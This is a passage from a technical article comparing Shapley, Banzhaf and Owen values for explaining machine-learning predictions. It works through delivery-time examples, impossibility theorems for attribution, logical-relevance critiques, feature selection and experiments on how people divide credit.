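| Either enough | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| Both needed | 8, 2, 2 | 9, 3, 3 | 15 |

The two records keep their 6 minutes in every game. But rain's value changes more than it does under the Shapley value, even though it should not depend on how often the company writes down the time of day. In the last two games, the totals also no longer match the 12 minutes.

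The protection also ends after the first copy. The merging axiom fixes the total for the two players who merge, but everyone else's value can change, including that of a third record. A record of rush hour adds something only when no other record is present. With three records, this happens in a quarter of the coalitions, so each record receives 1.5 minutes and together they receive 4.5. With ten records, the total is about 0.12 minutes. The total shrinks this way even in the additive game, where ten records would still share the full 6 minutes under the Shapley value. A company could therefore hide a sensitive feature among proxies more easily if the auditor used Banzhaf values.

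### Banzhaf values for tree models

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, argue for the Banzhaf value on practical grounds. They find it easier to interpret than the Shapley value, reading it as the expected change in the prediction when a feature is added. They also find it faster and more accurate to compute, and claim that the two values give essentially the same explanations.

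To test this, they trained two kinds of model on four data sets: a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many shallow trees with a maximum depth between 4 and 10, and a single tree with a depth setting between 10 and 100. For each prediction, they counted the swaps needed to turn the Shapley ranking of the top features into the Banzhaf ranking, then averaged the counts.

| Data | Rows | Boosted, top 3 | Boosted, top 10 | Single tree, top 3 | Single tree, top 10 |
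|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES health data | 8,023 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 304,887 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 1,543,718 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

The claim holds up well for most of the boosted ensembles, where one swap or less usually reconciles the top ten. It fails for the deep trees. Two random orders of the same ten features differ by about seven swaps on average, and two of the single trees come close to that. (The comparison is rough, because the measure also counts features that appear in only one of the two top tens.)

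Depth may matter because it limits how many features can share a dividend. In a tree of depth 4, no path from the root to a leaf uses more than four features, so the game has no joint effects among more than four. The Shapley and Banzhaf values divide the effects of such small groups similarly. A deep tree can have joint effects among dozens of features, and the Banzhaf shares of those effects are much smaller than the Shapley shares.

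The case that Banzhaf values are faster to compute is stronger. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and maximum depth $D$, the standard Shapley algorithm takes time that grows with $TLD^2$. Karczmarz and colleagues reduced this to $TLD$ for Shapley values and $TL$ for Banzhaf values. Banzhaf weights do not depend on coalition size, so the algorithm can store one number at each node, whereas the Shapley algorithm must store one for every size. In their experiments, the new algorithms were up to ten times as fast.

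They also built an artificial tree in which only one feature matters, so they knew the right answer. At a depth of about 50, rounding errors overwhelmed the Shapley values but were negligible for the Banzhaf values. Even on the boosted NHANES model, whose trees have a maximum depth of 4, different Shapley programs ranked the ten most important features differently. These results are good reasons to check the software, but they are not objections to the Shapley value itself, since a more careful program would compute the same quantity without the errors.

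For importance across a whole data set, there is a case in which the choice of weights makes no difference at all. Suppose every feature is yes or no, all combinations are equally common, and each feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that the sum of a feature's absolute attributions is then the same for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and any other rule of this form, namely

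$$\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|f(x)-f(x^{\neg i})\bigr|,$$

where $x^{\neg i}$ is the input $x$ with feature $i$ reversed. In the delivery model, where rain adds 4 or 10 minutes, its absolute attribution averages 3.5 minutes over the four kinds of trip, whether the analyst adds rain first, last or half the time each. For the wet rush hour alone, however, rain receives 3.5 minutes if it comes first and 5 if it comes last. Agreement on overall importance is therefore weak evidence that two rules explain a single prediction alike.

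### Rankings under noise

A further argument for the Banzhaf value comes from valuing training data. There the players are training examples, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. Training usually involves chance, so repeating it gives a different $v(S)$. Wang and Jia's Data Banzhaf method (2023) uses Banzhaf values because their rankings are stable under this kind of noise. The arithmetic behind that idea applies to features too. For any semivalue, the difference between two players' values is

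$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\bigl(p_{|S|}+p_{|S|+1}\bigr)\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

The weights $p_{|S|}+p_{|S|+1}$ always sum to 1. If the errors in the coalition values are independent and have the same variance, the error in the difference is smallest when these weights are all equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. With ten players and every coalition evaluated once, the standard deviation of the error in the difference is 0.09 times that of the error in one coalition value for Banzhaf, 0.24 times for Shapley, and 1.41 times for removing one player at a time.

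Small errors do not guarantee a reliable ranking, however, because the same weights also shrink the differences between players. Suppose two of the ten players differ only in how much removing each one from the full coalition reduces the coalition's value. The Shapley value retains 1/9 of that difference, and the Banzhaf value only 1/256. The Shapley error is less than three times as large as the Banzhaf error, but the retained difference is about 28 times as large, so the Shapley ranking is more reliable here. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), by Kwon and Zou, describes a similar trade-off, in which contributions to large coalitions can carry a clearer signal but averaging over coalition sizes can reduce the estimation error.

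With more players, analysts can evaluate only a sample of coalitions. The Banzhaf value suits sampling because a player's Banzhaf value is the average value of the coalitions that contain the player minus the average value of those that don't. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang and Jia's estimator calculates both averages from the sampled coalitions, so each one helps estimate every player's value.

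Liu and colleagues also propose an estimator, EASE, for Shapley, Banzhaf and other probabilistic values. It uses a pilot sample to fit a simpler game that approximates the real one and whose values are easy to calculate. It then uses further samples to correct for the difference between the two games. If the simpler game is additive, a player's value in it is the constant amount that the player adds, whatever the weights. The closer the approximation, the smaller the correction that has to be estimated by sampling. In their tests, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations. Accurate estimates of any of these values therefore need fewer evaluations, but this gives no reason to choose one value over another.

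### Weights chosen for a task

Once efficiency is no longer required, an analyst can choose the weights for a particular purpose. *FW-Shapley* (2025), a method for estimating such values quickly, uses a family with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The total weight on coalitions of size $s$ is

$$\binom{n-1}{s}\frac{\mathrm{B}(s+\beta,\;n-1-s+\alpha)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. (The formula in the paper shifts the coalition sizes by one.) In the terms of Dubey and colleagues, $t$ now follows a beta distribution. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Shapley value. Raising $\alpha$ favours small coalitions, and raising $\beta$ favours large ones.

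Suppose rain always adds 5 minutes, and rush hour adds 8 if either the clock or the flag shows it. The total difference from the base value is 13 minutes.

| Rule | Weight on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | Rain | Clock | Flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| $\alpha=4$, $\beta=1$ | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
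| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=4$ | 1/15, 4/15, 2/3 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Remove one feature | 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The ranking reverses partway down the table, and each version is right for some decision. If the company can afford to collect only one feature, it should keep the clock or the flag, because either is worth 8 minutes by itself. If it already has all three and wants to drop one, it should drop the clock or the flag, because the other makes up for the loss. A single importance ranking can't guide both decisions, because the same feature would have to rank both highest and lowest.

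*FW-Shapley* reports that, in earlier work, weighting coalition sizes unequally improved results in data valuation and made feature attributions more faithful to the model. If the analyst chose the weights by their score on the same test, the best weights can't score lower than the Shapley value, because it is one of the options, and their advantage may be due to chance. A fair comparison would choose the weights on one set of predictions and measure the results on another.

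The choice of weights also arises outside SHAP. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) presents both Shapley and Banzhaf versions of scores based on logical explanations.

### Dividing between groups first

The Owen value instead handles duplicated features by letting the analyst specify which features belong together. It divides the total between groups of features, then divides each group's share among its members. The calculation is like that of the Shapley value, except that the members of each group must arrive consecutively. All orders of the groups are equally likely, as are all orders within each group. The Owen value is therefore a random-order value, and it is efficient.

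If the clock and the flag form one group and rain forms another, four of the six orders remain.

| Order | Either enough: rain, clock, flag | Both needed: rain, clock, flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, clock, flag | 12, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 0 |
| Rain, flag, clock | 12, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 12 |
| Clock, flag, rain | 0, 12, 0 | 12, 0, 0 |
| Flag, clock, rain | 0, 0, 12 | 12, 0, 0 |
| Average | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 |

Rain is never added between the two records, so it keeps the 6 minutes it had before the company added the flag. It would still keep them if the group had ten records, and each record would then receive 0.6 minutes. Grouping also preserves the total for a feature that the analyst has split, such as the words "rush" and "hour" in a driver's note.

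Owen's axioms include efficiency, additivity and dummy, but two narrower conditions replace ordinary symmetry.

- *Symmetry across groups.* If two groups are interchangeable when each joins as a unit, their totals are equal.
- *Symmetry within groups.* If two members of the same group are interchangeable, they receive equal values.

Shapley's proof also works for the Owen value. For the unanimity game of a coalition $T$, the groups with members in $T$ share the dividend equally, and each group then splits its part equally among those members. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, prove that marginality can replace the additivity and dummy axioms, as it does in Young's theorem. They extend the result to Winter's version of the value, which allows groups within groups.

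The SHAP library's partition explainer takes a hierarchy of feature groups and divides credit among ever smaller groups, starting from the whole input. The user can supply the hierarchy or build it by clustering features that carry similar information. For text and images, neighbouring words or regions can form the groups.

The hierarchy also greatly reduces computation. Suppose 16 features are grouped into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on up to the whole input. Each feature then has one neighbouring branch at each of four levels, and that branch is either wholly present or wholly absent. Computing the feature's value therefore involves 16 coalitions that the feature can join, compared with 32,768 for an exact Shapley value.

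However, the attributions then depend on the hierarchy. In the next table, the clock and the flag still carry the same information, but the last row groups the clock with rain.

| Grouping | Either enough: rain, clock, flag | Both needed: rain, clock, flag |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley) | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Clock with flag | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 |
| Rain with clock | 3, 3, 6 | 9, 3, 0 |

In the last row, the flag receives twice as much as the clock in one game and nothing in the other, although the two are interchangeable. The axioms allow this because they require equal treatment only within a group or between whole groups. The analyst therefore needs to be able to give a reason for a grouping, such as two columns recording the same fact. In images, a boundary in the hierarchy can split a road sign between two groups unnoticed, and grouping then no longer preserves the sign's total.

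### Totals and rankings

Attributions need to add up when people use their numerical values, as with a bank's credit score. Karczmarz and colleagues quote an earlier paper that gives insurance premiums as another example.

Multiplying the Banzhaf values by a constant can make them add up to the correct total, but it undoes the protection from duplicates that merging provided. In the duplication games, the rescaled values are 4, 4 and 4 when either feature is enough, and 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4 when both are needed, so the clock and flag together get 8 or 4.8 minutes. Rescaling also breaks linearity, because each game needs a different constant, and it fails if the values sum to zero. An analyst who needs both a correct total and protection from duplicates is better off with the Owen value, provided the groups are known.

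An engineer who needs only a ranking can drop the efficiency axiom, but then has to justify the choice of weights. To check whether that choice matters, the engineer can average what each feature adds to coalitions of each size. If one feature's average is at least as high as another's at every size, every semivalue ranks it at least as high. In the original delivery model, rain adds 2 minutes more than rush hour both alone and when it joins second, so every semivalue puts rain exactly 2 minutes ahead. In the example with two records of rush hour, the averages are 5, 5 and 5 for rain and 8, 4 and 0 for the clock. Neither feature is ahead at every size, so the ranking depends on the weights, and the engineer has to choose them based on what the ranking is for.

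## What the axioms imply about model behaviour

None of the Shapley axioms specifies how a model's output responds when a feature changes by a realistic amount. Yet readers tend to take an attribution as a description of how the model behaves, whatever the analyst's purpose in choosing the weights. A loan applicant who learns that income counted heavily against them will expect a higher income to help, but that expectation needs an assumption beyond the axioms.

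### One attribution, three responses

Suppose a company has three models that estimate delivery time in minutes, and each adds the effect of distance to the effects of everything else. The company wants to explain the estimate for a 10 km trip relative to a baseline of 0 km.

| Model | 0 km | 9 km | 10 km | 11 km | Attribution at 10 km | Effect of one more km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
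| Levels off | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Peaks early | 0 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 20 | −2 |

The attribution is 20 in every row because it depends only on the values at 0 km and 10 km. The company therefore can't use it to work out whether a slightly longer route would raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this ambiguity affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means efficient, so the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity matters for models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$. In such a model, feature $j$ must receive

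$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)],$$

whatever the other functions are. To derive this from the Shapley axioms, one needs additivity, dummy and efficiency, but not symmetry, so choosing different orders of the features doesn't help. Nor does giving up efficiency for the Banzhaf value, which gives the same attributions as the Shapley value when there are no interactions.

### Testing a claim about the model

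Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Here, the user wants to know whether one more kilometre raises the estimate. The user sees the attributions but not the model, and answers yes or no, possibly with some randomness. The test's sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct yes across all models for which the answer is yes. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct no across all models for which the answer is no.

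The steady model and the one that levels off have the same attributions, so the user must answer yes with the same probability $p$ for both. Yes is correct for the first model and no for the second. Sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and specificity at most $1-p$, which gives

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

A user who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability $p$ already reaches a total of 1, so in this sense the attributions are no better than random guessing.

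The same argument applies to other questions about the model's response near an input. These include what change would get an applicant a better decision (recourse) and whether the model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

The argument requires a class of models flexible enough that two models can behave differently near the input but have the same attributions, because differences in their outputs elsewhere compensate. Some of the baseline distribution must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, or those differences would not affect the average. Neural networks are easily flexible enough.

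The missing premise is that the model responds to changes near the input as it does to changes between the baseline and the input. The attribution of 20 correctly describes the effect of reducing the distance from 10 km to 0, but few customers are interested in that change.

### What the theorem leaves open

A linear model satisfies the missing premise, so if the company knows that its model is linear, it can divide the 20 minutes by the 10 km and conclude that each kilometre adds 2 minutes. If it knew only that the estimate never falls as distance increases, it could rule out the model that peaks early, but not the one that levels off.

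The theorem is also about the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues write in their preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), that these methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing". Attributions could still be informative about most of the models that people fit. For example, suppose the model is $f(x)=ax+bx^2$, explained at $x=1$ with a baseline of 0, and that $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables. The attribution is $a+b$ and the slope is $a+2b$, and their signs differ in only about 10% of cases. In one setting that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. How often it is wrong in practice depends on the models people fit, so a theorem about a whole class of models cannot determine the rate.

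Attributions for several inputs can also show differences between models that a single attribution does not. At 11 km, distance receives 22 minutes in the steady model, 20 in the one that levels off and 18 in the one that peaks early. For the same reason, Bordt and von Luxburg's plots of SHAP values against a feature trace the model's curve when the model has no interactions. But those plots use additional evaluations of the model, so the user is no longer relying on one explanation.

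The main theorems don't cover conditional expectations when features are dependent, because one feature's attribution can then include the effects of others. This exception gives users little protection, since the conditional and marginal rules give the same attribution in a model with only one feature. The conditional rule then reveals no more about the slope than the marginal rule does.

### Asking the model directly

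To find out whether one more kilometre raises the estimate, the company can run the model at 11 km and compare. To find out whether any distance between 9 and 11 km changes the estimate, it can try random distances in that range. If a fraction $p$ of those distances would change it, $n$ trials all miss the change with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 10%, 44 trials have about a 99% chance of finding a change.

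Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of direct querying. In their experiments, they plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate and use random guessing as the benchmark. They conclude that repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex, once the user has defined a concrete task.

To define the question, the company must decide how large a change in the estimate matters. It must also decide whether to change the number of traffic lights along with the distance, since longer routes usually have more lights. Querying the model directly takes a lot of computation if the question covers many combinations of changes, and it requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant may not have. An applicant who uses an attribution to decide what to change still has to make the same kinds of choices.

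### When the top feature is logically irrelevant

A user might instead want to know which features were enough to guarantee a prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of features such that fixing all of them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, but fixing only some of them does not. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. One of its example functions has four yes/no inputs and can be read as a van alarm that sounds when the ignition is on and exactly one of three doors is open. When the ignition is on and all the doors are closed, the ignition is irrelevant because the closed doors alone guarantee that the alarm is silent.

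The Shapley calculation here treats every combination of inputs as equally likely and uses the average output as a coalition's value, where an output of 1 means that the alarm sounds. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations. The next table gives the averages when the analyst knows that some doors are closed.

| | No doors known | One door | Two doors | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition unknown | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
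| Ignition known to be on | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ignition's contribution | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives each column the same weight, so the ignition receives

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+0\right)=\tfrac{11}{64}\approx 0.17.$$

The prediction minus the base value is −3/16, which leaves −23/64 for the doors, or about −0.12 each. The irrelevant ignition has the largest attribution in absolute value, the measure that *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) uses for such comparisons.

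These attributions are exact and the features are independent, so neither estimation error nor correlation explains the result. It doesn't violate the dummy axiom either, because the ignition changes the average output when some doors are unknown. The signs of the attributions also show that the ignition pushed towards an alarm and the doors against it. The mistake is to read the largest attribution as the main reason the alarm stayed silent.

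Contrastive explanations, the smallest sets of features that could change the prediction, also contain only the doors. Opening any one door sets off the alarm, while switching off the ignition leaves it silent. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with the same pattern, in which changing any one of three features changes the prediction and the fourth is irrelevant. In general, a feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one.

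A relevant feature can also receive a Shapley value of zero. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions, at the input (0, 0, 1, 1), fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees the prediction, and so does fixing features 2 and 4. Feature 4 is relevant and feature 3 is irrelevant. But feature 4 contributes 1/8 when it joins feature 1 and −1/8 when it joins feature 2, and its larger contributions cancel in the same way, so its Shapley value is zero. Feature 3 receives 1/12.

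Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the type of failure. They add that their constructions suggest a significant number of cases, but the proofs don't establish how often these failures occur in trained models.

### Changing the game

A natural reply to the counterexamples is that the value function is at fault, since the Shapley formula only divides what it is given. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection that Shapley values for explanation can be defined in other ways, and answers that it uses a well-established definition, which it traces to Lundberg and Lee, among others. The counterexamples are therefore relevant to common practice, but they concern only one family of games.

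The alarm example supports the reply. We can give a coalition the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. A coalition then has the value 1 exactly when it contains all three doors, so the Shapley value gives each door 1/3 and the ignition zero.

For every classifier, the dummies of this game are exactly the irrelevant features. If a feature belongs to a smallest sufficient set, adding it to the rest of that set raises the value from 0 to 1, so it is not a dummy. Conversely, if adding a feature makes an insufficient coalition sufficient, any smallest sufficient set inside the enlarged coalition must include that feature, so the feature is relevant. Every relevant feature gets a positive score, because contributions in this game are never negative.

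Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a repair of this kind in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025), redefining the game but keeping the Shapley formula. In another 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues object that a game with only two values is too coarse, because two coalitions may both fail to guarantee the prediction even though one rules out many more adversarial examples. These are changed inputs that receive a different prediction, and the paper considers only those that change a minimal set of features.

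Their game is built from the contrastive explanations. Let there be $n$ of them, $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, and let $w_i$ be the number of adversarial examples that change exactly the features in $Y_i$. Fixing any feature in $Y_i$ rules all of these out, so

$$v(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,S\cap Y_i\neq\emptyset}w_i,\qquad \phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,j\in Y_i}\frac{w_i}{|Y_i|}.$$

The second formula is the Shapley value of this game, and it splits the weight of each contrastive explanation equally among its features. In the paper's example, changing features 1 and 2 together gives one adversarial example, changing 1 and 3 gives four, and changing 2 and 3 gives two. Feature 1 receives $(1/2+4/2)/3=5/6$, feature 2 receives 1/2 and feature 3 receives 1.

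The paper adds several axioms about logic to the familiar ones.

- *Consistency with relevancy.* A feature's score is non-zero exactly when the feature is relevant.
- *Monotonicity in contrastive explanations.* If every contrastive explanation that includes feature $i$ also includes feature $j$, then $j$ scores at least as high as $i$.
- *Independence from the model's output.* Renaming the classes leaves the scores unchanged.

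The last one addresses a weakness of averaging class labels. If a classifier's outputs 0, 1 and 2 stand for "van", "bicycle" and "drone", their average has no meaning, and renumbering the classes can change the SHAP ranking.

Efficiency becomes $\gamma$-efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to a number $\gamma$ that need not be the prediction minus the base value. In the example, $\gamma$ is 7/3, the number of adversarial examples (seven) divided by the number of contrastive explanations (three). For the paper's Banzhaf version, $\gamma$ is whatever the scores add up to, so the condition rules out very little.

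Unlike SHAP scores, the new scores satisfy consistency with relevancy. But they do not measure how far the ignition shifted the chance of an alarm, and they have no sign, so they do not show whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. Logical relevance also does not depend on how common a situation is, so a feature that matters in one combination in a million is as relevant as one that matters in half of all combinations, although the weights partly correct for this.

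The new scores can also be slow to compute, because a model can have exponentially many contrastive explanations. In Huang and colleagues' tests on boosted trees for vehicle data, the new scores took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP. They were faster than SHAP on single decision trees, but that comparison used a general-purpose SHAP algorithm instead of the fast one for trees. The new scores and SHAP often ranked the top features differently, but Huang and colleagues did not test which ranking served users better.

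### Choosing which features to keep

People also use Shapley values to select features, typically by keeping those with the highest scores. In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against the goal of selection.

Suppose a company wants to predict delivery times from two of three measurements, A, B and C. A and B are strongly correlated, and C is independent of both. The table shows the percentage of variance that each combination explains.

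| A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 70 | 70 | 75 |

The Shapley values are 27.5 for A, 27.5 for B and 20 for C. If the company keeps the top two, A and B, they explain 55%, although A and C would explain 70%. This happens because B's Shapley value includes credit for what B explains when A is absent.

Symmetry causes a further problem because any symmetric score gives the interchangeable features A and B equal values. A cutoff must then keep both or neither, but the best pair includes only one of them. Equal scores are reasonable for describing what A and B have in common, but selection requires treating them differently. Selecting features by score needs the additional premise that a good set consists of features with high individual scores.

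### Axioms for finding predictors

A scientist may instead want to find every feature that helps to predict an outcome. The Shapley value can credit a predictor with a zero coefficient because that predictor is correlated with a useful one, as in the regression of delivery time on distance and traffic lights.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* criticizes the dummy axiom as too strict about when a score must be zero, claiming that a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of all other features. This slightly overstates the problem, since two useless features correlated only with each other are both dummies and so score zero.

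Verdinelli and Wasserman replaced the Shapley axioms with three others for regression. Let $m(X)$ be the average outcome given the features.

- *Functional dependence.* A feature scores zero exactly when $m$ does not depend on it.
- *Freedom from correlation.* A feature's score is the same as it would be if the feature were independent of the others, with everything else unchanged.
- *Agreement with linear models.* If $m$ is linear, a feature's score is the square of its coefficient.

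The same regression, again with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, shows the difference.

| Coefficients of distance and lights | Shapley shares of $R^2$ | Verdinelli and Wasserman | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.38 and 0.14 | 0.36 and 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.56 and 0.08 | 0.64 and 0 | 0.64 |

Their scores in the first row add up to 0.40. The remaining 0.12 comes from the correlation between the two predictors. The second axiom excludes it, so these axioms are incompatible with efficiency. *A Principled Approach* reports that Verdinelli and Wasserman also proposed looser axioms about computation and statistical inference, which their own measure doesn't fully satisfy.

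The same paper treats freedom from correlation as optional. Its minimal axiom gives zero to exactly those features that add nothing to the rest, which is close to functional dependence. The two coincide if the outcome is $m(X)$ plus independent noise. They differ if, for example, distance determines the average delivery time but traffic determines only how much the times vary. A company that promises a latest arrival time would then need to know about traffic, which scores above zero under the minimal axiom but zero under functional dependence.

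The minimal axiom determines which features have non-zero scores, but not the formula for the scores. In the first row of the table, it permits both the squared coefficients, 0.36 and 0.04, and the loss of $R^2$ from removing each predictor, 0.27 and 0.03. Statisticians call the set of features with non-zero scores the Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes all other features uninformative about the outcome. Statistical tests can check whether a feature belongs to this set, with a known limit on how often a useless feature passes, but keeping the highest-ranked features provides no such limit.

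Even so, researchers disagree about which features should receive zero attribution. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, along with many other methods, for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a model predicts the true duration of each delivery from the duration recorded by a faulty clock and the clock's error. The error is unrelated to the true duration, but subtracting it from the recorded duration gives the true duration exactly.

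If the true duration and the error are independent with equal variances, the recorded time alone explains half the variance of the duration, the error alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The recorded time's Shapley share is therefore 3/4 and the error's is 1/4. For someone looking for causes of slow deliveries, the error's share is a false positive. But the minimal axiom requires the error to have a non-zero score, because half of the variance becomes unpredictable without it.

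## Whether people accept the axioms and benefit from the explanations

Whether the axioms match people's own ideas about credit is an empirical question, and so is whether attributions that satisfy them help anyone. These questions are separate, and proofs cannot settle either. Someone who divides credit exactly as the Shapley value does might still misread a SHAP chart, and the chart might improve the decisions of someone who rejects one of the axioms.

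### Two tests with very small models

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with people's explanations of two simple models. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, and assumed that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model.

In one task, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 by dividing it between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has only one of the symptoms, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. In the other task, 52 people read about three men who won a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and participants divided the $5 among them.

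Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each task with SHAP and LIME, and in the second task with DeepLIFT as well. They report much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other methods. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. Either of the first two men could have won $4, so they split that amount equally, and the first man gets the extra dollar.

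Knowing the most common answer does not tell us how many people gave it. The tasks also rule out few alternatives to the Shapley value. Fever and cough are interchangeable, so any symmetric rule that divides the full 2 points gives each of them 1. The prize task rules out more, because an equal split between the two men who contributed would give them $2.50 each, which differs from their Shapley values. But the Banzhaf value agrees with the Shapley value in both tasks, since no dividend involves more than two players. Neither task tests consistency, because each involves only one model.

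This kind of test needs small models, because participants have to be able to work out an explanation themselves. But people who already understand a model have little need for an explanation. Their agreement shows that SHAP values look reasonable in simple cases, which is weak evidence that they would help someone with a model that has hundreds of features.

### How people divide a group's earnings

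Economists have tested the axioms more directly, with people as the players. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people to divide money among three others in seven games. The decision makers' own pay did not depend on how they divided it. In one version, the recipients had earned valuable items by answering quiz questions, while in another they received the items at random. A third version described three hypothetical musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio. Nobody could earn anything alone in any of the games.

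Participants had to divide the whole amount, so the experiment could not test efficiency. Symmetry held well on average, with no significant difference between the payments to interchangeable recipients in any game. However, De Clippel and Rozen had excluded 12 people who split the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable, which removed some clear violations of symmetry.

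To test additivity, de Clippel and Rozen compared two games that differ only by an extra $30 that the three recipients earn together. If people would split that $30 equally, additivity requires each recipient to get $10 more. (The amounts in the musicians' version were ten times as large.) Average payments met this requirement in eight of nine comparisons. The evidence for individuals is weaker. Among those who split unequally in at least one of the two games, only 17, 14 and 24 people in the three versions satisfied the requirement exactly for every recipient, though de Clippel and Rozen point out that a little noise is enough to break an exact equality.

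The dummy axiom failed clearly. In one game, two recipients could earn $60 together, and the third never added anything.

| | Quiz | Random items | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | 89 | 112 | 85 |
| Dummy's average share of the total | 19% | 22% | 16% |
| People who gave the dummy nothing | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| People who split the total equally | 41% | 51% | 26% |
| Estimated weight on the Shapley value | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

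The last row comes from a model in which people mix the Shapley value with an equal split. In the $60 game, the Shapley value gives $30, $30 and $0, and the equal split gives $20 each. A weight of 0.37 on the Shapley value predicts payments of about $23.70, $23.70 and $12.60, close to the average payments of $24.30, $24.36 and $11.34 in the quiz version. Casajus and Huettner's weakened version of Young's theorem leads to the same family of mixtures.

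D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, found that this pattern does not hold when players can earn something alone. They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 75 and 74 participants after excluding rushed or nonsensical responses. Participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three video game characters, and the website again required them to allocate all 60 pieces.

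In one of their games, A earns 20 alone, while B and C earn 5 each. A and B together earn 60, B and C earn 45, and A and C earn 30. The Shapley value gives A and B 25 each and C 10, because B adds more than A does by joining C, which makes up for B earning less alone. In games of this type, most people chose something between an equal split and giving everything to A. They gave much more weight to what each character could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

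The same habit led them to violate additivity. D'Eon and Larson raised every character's solo earnings by the same amount and left all the other values unchanged. By symmetry and efficiency, everyone's share of the added game is zero, so additivity requires the same division as before. Only 58% of the comparisons met this requirement, and most of those came from people who always split equally. Participants were thus reacting to a difference that the Shapley value ignores, much like the one between the "both needed" and "each adds 6" delivery models.

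Symmetry again held in most divisions, about 87% of those tested. In games with a dummy player, only 11% of divisions gave that player nothing. A weaker condition, local monotonicity, requires that a player who never contributes less than another receive at least as much. It held in 89% of divisions in one experiment and 96% in the other, although an equal split always satisfies it.

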